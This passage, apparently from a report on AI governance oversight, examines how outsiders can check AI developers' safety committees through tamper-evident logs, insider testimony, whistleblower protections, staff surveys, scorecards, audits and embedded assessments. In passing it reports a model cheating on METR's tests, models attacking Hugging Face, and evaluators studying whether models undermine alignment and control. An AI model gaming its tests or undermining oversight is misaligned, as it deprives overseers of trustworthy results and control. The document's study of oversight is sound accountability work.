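| 3 | 2 April: company releases model with monitor on | 8c02 | e7d9 |

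Suppose that in June an employee changes "fails" to "passes" in the first entry. Its fingerprint becomes 19b6, but the second entry still contains a41f, so anyone who checks the log will see the mismatch. If the employee corrects the second entry, its fingerprint changes too, and the third entry no longer matches. Rewriting all three entries would make the log consistent again, but the final fingerprint would no longer be e7d9.

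This helps only if someone outside the company has kept a copy of e7d9. Otherwise the company could rewrite the whole chain undetected. To prevent this, the company could send the latest fingerprint to a regulator every week, or print it in a newspaper. The fingerprint would not reveal what the entries say, so the company could do this without publishing any test results. When an auditor later read the full log, they could recalculate the fingerprints and compare the last one with the outside copy.

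Hash-chaining a log doesn't guarantee that its entries were true when someone wrote them. If the safety team had recorded a pass on 3 March for a model that had failed, the chain would preserve the false entry. A company could also keep a second, private log and show auditors only the more favorable one, unless it had to deposit fingerprints from every log it kept.

The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody entered. If Microsoft and OpenAI had kept such a log in 2022, and nobody had recorded the Indian test, every fingerprint would still have matched. Developers could partly address this by connecting the log to the computers that run the models, so that a model can't answer the public until the software finds an approval for that exact version. Engineers with enough access could still bypass this check, and an auditor would have to test whether it covers partners' servers as well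 as the developer's own.

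## Testimony from insiders

A developer's current and former staff may remember events that nobody logged. Outsiders learned about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India because a former OpenAI employee repeated what colleagues had told him. Staff can also describe how the company treated a safety governance body in practice, which its records rarely show.

### What insiders can add to documents

It usually takes two witnesses to establish whether management told a committee the truth. In the invented Model Safety Board example, a tester knows that the model gave working help with a cyberattack, and a board member knows that the twelve-page summary didn't mention it. Neither could discover the omission alone. If an outsider interviews only the board members, they may sincerely say that they were thoroughly briefed.

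Insiders also know whether anyone expected a body or a written commitment to matter, which outsiders can't learn from reading the document. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told a court that the company's charter, its public pledge to put safety and broad benefit first, had been a "smoke screen" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). He thought it attracted idealistic recruits without restraining the company.

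A committee also depends on staff to bring it bad news, which they can't do if they don't know it exists. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 addressed their letter to three of its safety governance bodies, so at least some safety staff knew of these bodies and thought them worth writing to. The letter doesn't show whether an engineer on a product team could have named any of them.

### Four kinds of witness

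| Witness | Best placed to describe | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff | What they sent to the body, and whether its instructions reached them | They can lose their jobs for talking |
| Former staff | The same, up to the day they left | Their knowledge goes out of date, and exit agreements may restrict them |
| Former directors | What management told the board | They may never learn what management held back |
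| Members of the body | Whether it meets, what it reads, how it decides | They are judging their own work, and owe the company confidentiality |

Current staff sometimes speak publicly in large numbers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. But signing a letter about the whole industry is much safer than saying that one's own employer ignores its safety committee.

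Members who assess the committee's effectiveness are partly assessing their own work. They are more believable when they say it achieved nothing than when they call it effective, because failure is embarrassing to admit.

### How to weigh testimony

An outsider should ask whether the witness saw the events and spoke under oath, how specific the claim is, whether independent evidence supports it, and what the witness stands to gain or lose. Several former OpenAI directors and employees have given evidence about the company, many of them in Elon Musk's lawsuit, and their accounts vary a good deal on these points.

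| Witness | Basis of the claim | Setting | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasha McCauley, former director | First-hand on the board's doubts | Sworn video testimony | Has to defend her vote to fire Sam Altman |
| Mira Murati, former technology chief | First-hand on her own talk with Altman | Sworn video testimony | Runs another AI company |
| Rosie Campbell, former safety employee | First-hand on her team | Sworn, with cross-examination | OpenAI closed her team |
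| Todor Markov, former researcher | First-hand on what Altman told staff, inference about what he knew | Court declaration | Works at Anthropic, but holds OpenAI shares |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, former researcher | Hearsay about the test in India | Newspaper interview | Was campaigning for the right to speak out |

Kokotajlo's evidence is hearsay and looks the weakest in the table, yet Microsoft eventually confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India. An outsider who dismissed it would have missed this case, so hearsay is a reason to look for a document or a better witness.

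A single witness can also mix firsthand knowledge with hearsay. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's testimony that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She was present and can speak for her own doubts. She also said the directors had heard that Altman and Greg Brockman were phoning employees to complain of an "evil coup", but she must have learned of those calls from other people.

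Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, and opposing lawyers can question them, but neither safeguard improves their memories. The Mendocino Voice reported that Campbell said she learned at the end of 2024 that the AGI Readiness and Superalignment teams would both close, but OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment in May 2024. Either the witness or the reporter seems to have confused two events. The letter from Axon's nine departing board members was not sworn, but it is better evidence than much of the trial testimony because Axon could have disproved its details.

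Specific claims are easier to disprove. At a Senate hearing in September 2024, Helen Toner, another former director, said her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line" (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*). That may well be right, but it doesn't identify a particular guardrail or occasion. David Evan Harris, who had worked on two safety-related teams at Meta, told the senators that "those teams do not exist" any more, which Meta could have refuted with a staff list if they still existed.

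Some of the best-known testimony has no bearing on governance. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026 over fears that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days, and The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that city lawmakers then invited him to a hearing on AI safeguards. His fears may be justified, but they don't help an outsider work out whether Anthropic's trust or its board committee functions.

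Agreement among witnesses is stronger evidence when they learned what they know separately. Toner and McCauley both distrusted Altman, but they sat on the same board, and Ilya Sutskever had sent that board a memo accusing Altman of lying. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent discoveries would be. Most of Kahn's six sources described the same shortage of computing power at OpenAI that Jan Leike complained about. That is stronger corroboration, although the sources too may have talked to one another.

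Witnesses' interests can be hard to assess. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI has argued Musk sued mainly to damage a competitor. That is a good reason to suspect the selection of evidence, since Musk's lawyers decided which witnesses to call, but a weaker reason to doubt a particular witness's honesty. Markov works for a rival of OpenAI, but told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he would lose money if Musk won.

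*Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) notes that Murati runs Thinking Machines Lab. She too therefore has a commercial reason to want OpenAI to look bad. Her account of what Altman told her about the safety review is still strong evidence, because it concerns one model and one conversation, and OpenAI's lawyers could contradict it if it were false.

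Campbell, who gave evidence for Musk, said that his own AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to a court report carried by Sarkariforms. Witnesses who only want to please the side that called them don't usually say such things, so the remark makes the rest of her testimony more credible. It is weaker evidence about xAI itself, because she was apparently judging the company from outside.

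She also said she had signed the 2023 staff letter asking for Altman's return because she feared that without him OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Anyone who read the letter as a vote of confidence in Altman would have been wrong about at least these two signers.

Expert witnesses should be distinguished from insiders, because a newspaper summary can make them sound alike. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, told the jury that no board should accept a chief executive releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely saying that none was necessary. He was responding to facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume. Murati contradicted one of those assumptions, testifying that she had sent the model for review anyway.

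The testimony is strong evidence that in 2023 some of OpenAI's directors did not trust what management told them. It is weaker evidence that Altman lied on any given occasion, which he denies. McCauley left the board in November 2023, and Campbell left the company after her team closed, so neither can say much about how OpenAI's committees worked in 2026.

### Non-disparagement terms

For years, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that barred them from criticising the company for life. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Outsiders could therefore conclude very little from a former employee's silence, because they couldn't tell whether the person was content or afraid to speak.

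In May 2024, after press reports about the terms, OpenAI said it would remove them from its standard exit papers and release most former employees from them. Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares. In his declaration, Markov accuses Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew. In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Markov, Campbell and Kokotajlo, asked the judge in Musk's case to hear their criticisms of OpenAI. Under the old terms, doing so could have cost them their shares.

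The agreements could also forbid people from mentioning that the agreements existed. An outsider who interviews a former employee of any AI developer should therefore ask early whether they have signed anything that limits their answers, and even a refusal to say is informative.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, and much of what worried the signers was legal.

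OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that no other company in its index had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Outsiders can learn from such a policy whether staff can report anonymously and whether a report can reach the directors without passing through a manager. To learn whether anyone uses the policy, they would also need the number of reports each year and their outcomes.

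### Protections in California and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

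Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and must share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This creates records that an auditor could ask for. If a board received no reports for two years, the company might be very safe, or employees might not trust the channel.

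The California act covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators. It protects only employees, so a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could not rely on it.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including former workers, contractors, shareholders and non-executive directors. Since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. It also protects people who go public, but generally only if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, or if there is an imminent danger to the public or a serious risk of retaliation. An employer who punishes someone after a report has to prove that the punishment was unconnected to it. A researcher in San Francisco with a US contract might have trouble using these rules,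 even if the company sells its models in Europe.

Under both laws, an insider reporting that a safety committee never meets has to connect the complaint to a danger or a breach. This is easiest if the company has promised in its safety framework that the committee will review each model, because California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

### The dismissals of October 2026

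OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the end of September 2026. The first press report, on 1 October, said the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its models' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had let two outside groups examine its internal records of the attack. One was METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and the other was Redwood Research. Korbak was the groups' technical contact.

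Each of the three described a different conversation about why they had to leave:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
- Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers' joint letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
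- Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she said she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

OpenAI says a "thorough investigation" found that the safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators inside the company.

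All three researchers know first-hand what OpenAI told them, but not its actual reasons for firing them. Nobody in the dispute has spoken under oath. The researchers' accounts are more specific than OpenAI's, which includes no date, document or act. Companies often keep quiet about why they fired someone, partly for legal reasons, so OpenAI's public vagueness is only weak evidence that it had something to hide. If Korbak is right that OpenAI didn't give him written reasons, that is harder to explain, because telling him privately would not have exposed anyone.

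Some of this could still be checked. Wang's request to the IT department should have left a dated record, but that record would not show whether she opened the inbox after she stopped needing it. METR knows what Korbak sent, but declined to comment on the firings. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three of them with any specific concerns.

In a similar dispute in 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that he was fired rather than warned because of a memo on the company's security that he had shared with some of its directors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, took this as retaliation against a whistleblower. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. If Aschenbrenner is right,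 the company punished someone for informing its own board, which would give outsiders direct evidence that the board was not well informed.

The three researchers wrote in 2026 that their firings were making colleagues "afraid to speak". They can't easily prove this, since they no longer work at OpenAI and are relying on what others have told them. But the claim is plausible, because an employee who saw Korbak lose his job and heard his explanation would probably be more careful with METR, even if OpenAI had a good but undisclosed reason for firing him. Secrecy about the reason makes the effect worse, because staff can't tell which conversations are safe.

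The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. It had not done so by 16 November, when it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Anonymous staff surveys

A survey could test the claim about fear, and would avoid relying on the few people willing to speak publicly. The questions should be about things that staff have seen or done, because their opinions of "safety culture" are difficult to interpret. An outsider might ask:

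1. Before today, had you heard of the Safety and Security Committee?
2. In the past year, have you helped prepare anything for it?
3. If so, did the version it received describe the results accurately?
4. Could you send it a concern without going through your manager?
5. Have you seen the company delay or change a release because of it?
6. In the past year, have you kept quiet about a safety concern because you feared the consequences?

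When a survey asks staff whether they have heard of a safety committee, it would help to ask about an invented one too. If 15% say they have heard of the invented committee, the figure for the real one is too high by roughly that amount.

The response rate matters more than the number of responses, since the people who are most afraid may be the least likely to reply. Suppose 20% of those who respond have never heard of the committee. The true figure for the whole staff depends on everyone else:

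| Response rate | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 76% |
| 60% | 12% | 52% |
| 80% | 16% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% | 24% |

The lowest figure assumes that everyone who didn't reply knows the committee, and the highest assumes that none of them do. The true figure is usually between the two, but a survey with a 30% response rate can't show where. For a company with a few hundred safety staff, an 80% response rate would be a sensible target.

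Staff also need to believe the survey is anonymous. In a group as small as OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which had seven people, a manager could easily guess who wrote what. The organisers should therefore not publish results for groups of fewer than about ten.

For the most sensitive questions, outsiders can use randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly, so a "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone. If 200 people take part, about 100 will say "yes" because of the coin. If 124 people say "yes", then about 24 of the 100 honest answers were "yes", or 24%. The method makes the estimate less precise, with a margin of error here of about 13 percentage points either way.

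A company could skew the results of a staff survey without changing any answers. It could leave out contractors, or include thousands of sales staff who have no reason to know about model testing. It could send the survey from a manager's account, run it the week after a popular bonus, insist on vague questions, or keep the right to decide whether to publish. The outside organisation should therefore choose the questions, draw the sample from a full staff list, hold the raw data and publish on a date fixed in advance.

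No leading AI developer appears to have let outsiders run such a survey about its safety governance bodies. Apollo Research, one of the assessors now working inside OpenAI, could not simply add one under its current terms, because it may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Outsiders can survey former employees without the company's permission. Many list their old jobs online, so a researcher could put the same six questions to everyone who left a developer's safety teams in the past two years. Former employees may be more critical than those who stayed, but that matters less for factual questions, such as whether they had ever heard of the committee.

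## Reviews by outsiders, with and without inside access

Researchers can also grade a developer on public evidence. Like a survey of former staff, this doesn't require the company's permission. Researchers can learn much more if the company gives them inside access, but the company then usually has a say in what they see and publish.

### Scorecards built on public evidence

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. They read company documents, press reports and test results, and emailed each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. On its scale, 4.0 is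 an A and 2.0 is a C.

| Company | Overall score | Grade for governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Three of the four indicators in the governance grade are about whistleblowing: whether the company's policy is public, how good it is, and whether staff can safely use it. The fourth is whether the company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. The experts chose their own weights, but if they had counted every indicator in a domain equally, legal structure would have made up about 4% of a company's overall score. Anthropic's B may reflect its whistleblowing policy more than its board and trust, though a reader might take it as a verdict on those two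 bodies.

The evidence stops in early June 2026, so the grade also does not reflect Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to a job at the company or anything in the S-1.

The institute acknowledges that the index's main weakness is that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also has trouble distinguishing a company that does little from one that publishes little. The experts disagreed over how to treat missing information. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. A lack of reports means little at a company with no known channel for reporting problems.

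A second scorecard has stricter rules of evidence. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that all but one of them had made to the US government in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had kept that part of the commitment. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13%.

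These percentages measure how many promises a company has published evidence of keeping, which can be far fewer than it has kept. If two companies have each done 20 of the 30 things, but one publishes evidence for 18 of them and the other for six, the first scores 60% and the second 20%. Wang and colleagues found the lowest scores on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security but chosen not to publish details that could help thieves.

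The rules can also favour a company, because Wang and colleagues did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis. One indicator is whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. Kahn reported in 2024, before the cut-off, that OpenAI had deprived its Superalignment team of computing power, but under these rules his report could not have lowered OpenAI's score. The Future of Life Institute does count journalism, and its experts marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, even though its whistleblowing policy was reasonable.

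A point on a scorecard can rest on proof or on a company's claim, depending on what the indicator measures. If the indicator is whether a company has published its whistleblowing policy, the published document is proof. By June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. Outside tests of a model also produce results that don't depend on the company's claims. But most of what outsiders want to know about a safety governance body concerns its conduct, and a company document about conduct is only a claim.

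| Evidence behind the score | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A published whistleblowing policy | Staff have certain rights on paper | Whether they can use them safely |
| A safety framework that names a committee | The company says the committee reviews models | Whether it has reviewed any |
| A survey answer about outside testing | The company has committed itself to an answer | Whether the answer is true, unless the tester confirms it |
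| A press report of retaliation | Someone has made a specific accusation | Whether it is true, and how common such cases are |

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify what evidence would show that the company had kept it, and suggest that companies report progress after six months. For example, a developer that promises committee review of every major model could agree to publish the date of each review. Scorers could then compare those dates with the models' release dates instead of giving a point for the promise.

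### Compliance reviews

A company can hire an outside reviewer to check whether it follows its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to such compliance reviews. The reviewer does not judge whether the framework itself is good, so a company with weak rules can pass easily.

How much a compliance review can establish about a safety governance body depends on the information the reviewer gets. Homewood and colleagues' four kinds of information can be matched to the six questions like this:

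| Question | Useful evidence | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| Does the body exist? | Charter, organisation chart | Structural |
| Who sits on it? | Organisation chart, signed statements, interviews with executives | Structural |
| Does it meet? | Minutes, or a seat in the room | Structural, operational |
| Is it informed? | The reports members received, compared with the original test results | Procedural, technical |
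| Does it decide? | Approval emails, request tickets, a seat in the room | Procedural, operational |
| Are its decisions followed? | Step-by-step observation of the work, system logs | Operational, technical |

Homewood and colleagues put board minutes in the structural group, along with press releases and organisation charts. This makes sense if one treats minutes as the company's account of itself, even though they describe real meetings. They also rate the confidentiality of organisation charts as low, minutes as medium, and test results and system logs as high. A company will therefore be most reluctant to hand over test results and system logs, which would answer the hardest questions.

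In the invented Model Safety Board example, a reviewer with only structural information would read the charter and minutes and find nothing wrong. A reviewer who also had procedural information would see the twelve-page summary and perhaps the emails in which the chief executive promised customers a date. Only a reviewer with technical information, in this case the original test results and the engineering log, would learn that the summary left out a dangerous result and that engineers switched on the misuse monitor months late.

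Homewood and colleagues also describe three levels of ambition for a review. The "Big Four" in their scheme are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
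| Method | Grade the framework's promises as written | Test a short list of controls | Test a detailed list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | It delays nothing | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in more areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company likes | Every year | Every year |

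A company that chose the minimalist option throughout could schedule the review for a month when it expected to do well, and launch its next model whatever the result. Homewood and colleagues see the minimalist option as a realistic first step. It may well be one for a company that then goes further, but outsiders shouldn't give such a review much weight until the company does.

Even a thorough reviewer can't tell whether a developer has kept a promise if the wording is too vague. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called its own risk thresholds "speculative", and Google DeepMind's term "appropriate governance function" could describe almost any group of managers. Homewood and colleagues suggest that in such cases the reviewer report that the wording was too vague to judge.

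No single type of firm is well suited to compliance reviews of AI developers. Accounting firms have long experience of compliance work but know little about advanced AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but as of 2025 they had never done a compliance review. A team drawn from both would have the necessary experience and technical knowledge, but each firm could blame the other for a missed problem.

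Staff may also behave differently in front of a reviewer. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told auditors about problems they had not raised with senior management, and other research in which employees kept quiet for fear of retaliation. If people know the date of the annual review, they can make things look better beforehand. Sitting in on a committee meeting is a good way to see whether members ask hard questions, but the members know someone is watching, so a reviewer should compare the meeting with the records of meetings that no outsider attended.

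### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach equally reassuring conclusions from very different amounts of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels to show how far an audit relies on the company's own word. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to head OpenAI's AGI Readiness team.

| Level | Length | Access to governance records and staff | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
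|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Organisation chart, signed statements, interviews with key staff about reporting lines | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Decision records, escalation logs, past incidents, interviews across several departments | Problems in areas it did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
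| 3, high | Years | Any decision, process or relevant employee; continuous access to internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; inspections and interviews at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

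At each of the first three levels, the auditor has to assume something that a dishonest company could exploit. A level 1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A level 2 auditor reads a sample of real decision records and assumes that the rest are similar. A level 3 auditor can look anywhere and would catch most cover-ups, but still relies on monitoring equipment that the company might have compromised and on at least one of the auditors being honest and competent.

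Brundage and colleagues think auditors could rule out serious deception only at level 4. At that level, several teams would work independently, arrive with little warning, offer rewards to whistleblowers and attack their own monitoring system to test whether it could be fooled. The approach follows the verification of arms control treaties, in which each side expects the other to cheat.

Level 4 was not feasible when Brundage and colleagues published the scheme in January 2026. They thought that if investment began soon, level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable systems, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of those developers.

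Level 2 might be enough to answer many questions about a safety committee. Boeing's directors neglected airplane safety, and their own minutes and agendas showed it. An auditor with decision records and interviews in several departments would probably also find the failures of the invented Model Safety Board, because the testers knew about the missing result and the engineers knew when they switched on the monitor. The higher levels are meant for cases where the company tells those people to lie.

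An audit can also mislead by examining too little, even if its findings are accurate. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may check a company's best-known model thoroughly while a riskier one goes unexamined. For example, an auditor who confirmed that the joint safety board reviewed GPT-4 before its worldwide launch could have missed the earlier test in India. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to study the whole company, including models that it uses only internally.

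They also say that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, meaning they should treat the refusal as evidence against the company. The judge in the Boeing case reasoned similarly about the missing minutes. An auditor has a better basis for this inference than a journalist does, because the auditor has asked for a specific document under an agreement that covers it.

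Brundage and colleagues have a stake in auditing, since several of them work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which assess AI developers and could expect more work if audits became standard. That is a reason for caution about their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, but it doesn't affect the reasoning about what each level can detect.

### Reviews by METR

METR's work in 2026 shows what outsiders can get from a developer that cooperates. In June, METR (2026) published the results of its tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR access to the model, including its unedited reasoning, and had answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication.

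The approved post reported that METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup, so OpenAI evidently allowed at least one unflattering result. The need for approval may still limit METR's independence, since readers can't know whether METR left anything out to obtain it.

In October METR reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models with aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it thought the main reason was the models' limited abilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that were withheld from the public version, so readers have to trust its judgement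 of those.

METR's review goes deeper than a scorecard because it assessed Anthropic's argument, not just whether the company had published one. But it was still a review of what Anthropic wrote about its models. Anthropic says that its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust both receive risk reports. An outsider could ask both bodies whether they noticed the weaknesses METR found before METR did, and what they did about them.

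### Embedded assessments at OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Mowshowitz.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that how a company runs and supervises a model, including how it responds to worrying behaviour, can affect the risk as much as the model's own properties. This second point applies directly to safety governance bodies.

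OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, named the first four assessors:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site from early December; one public report |
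| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) so far; a second study, of monitoring, agreed provisionally | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see a handful of models, a selection of internal tests, many transcripts and some safety documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know what it could not examine.

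OpenAI will also see the reports before the public does. It can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors may explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the agreement.

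Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and this restriction may matter more. Apollo argued for embedding partly because of the danger from models in internal use, long before release. The public will therefore not see some of the findings that embedding was meant to make possible, although OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full report.

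### The attestation rule

Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which is called an attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the Safety Advisory Group approved a model for internal use before seeing an important test result. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it, or if Apollo found a dated message showing when the group received the result. Otherwise, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something employees had said, and that this weakened Apollo's conclusions.

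The rule has a reasonable purpose. Employees can be wrong, and an assessor shouldn't publish one person's remark as a finding without checking it. A formal confirmation is also worth more than an anonymous quotation because it commits the company to a statement that later evidence could disprove.

But the rule is a particular problem for anyone studying governance. Test results are kept on file, but the best evidence of whether a committee understood them may be someone's memory. Asking for an attestation could also reveal the source. If only three people attended a meeting, OpenAI would have a good idea who had described it. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, employees might avoid saying anything that would need confirming.

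### The promise and the pilot

Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge, though he is glad it exists and thinks well of the assessors. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different set of commitments, the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but it worries him that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

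In OpenAI's favour, it calls this a first phase, and it is sensible to be careful with secrets during an outsider's first weeks inside a company. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Outsiders can check then whether the terms have moved closer to the pledge.

The four assessors are examining models, training, tests and monitoring, not safety governance bodies. OpenAI's list of what Apollo will receive in its first stage includes training data, records of changes to training and conversations with researchers, but no release decisions or committee papers. This fits OpenAI's earlier description of outside review. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations "conducted on frontier models", which excludes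 assessments of committees.

Full employee-level access would have helped only in part. An assessor who could read internal messages and talk freely to staff might learn a good deal about the internal Safety Advisory Group. But most employees cannot read the minutes of a board committee, such as the Safety and Security Committee, or attend its meetings. To examine that committee, an assessor would need an agreement that explicitly covers its records.

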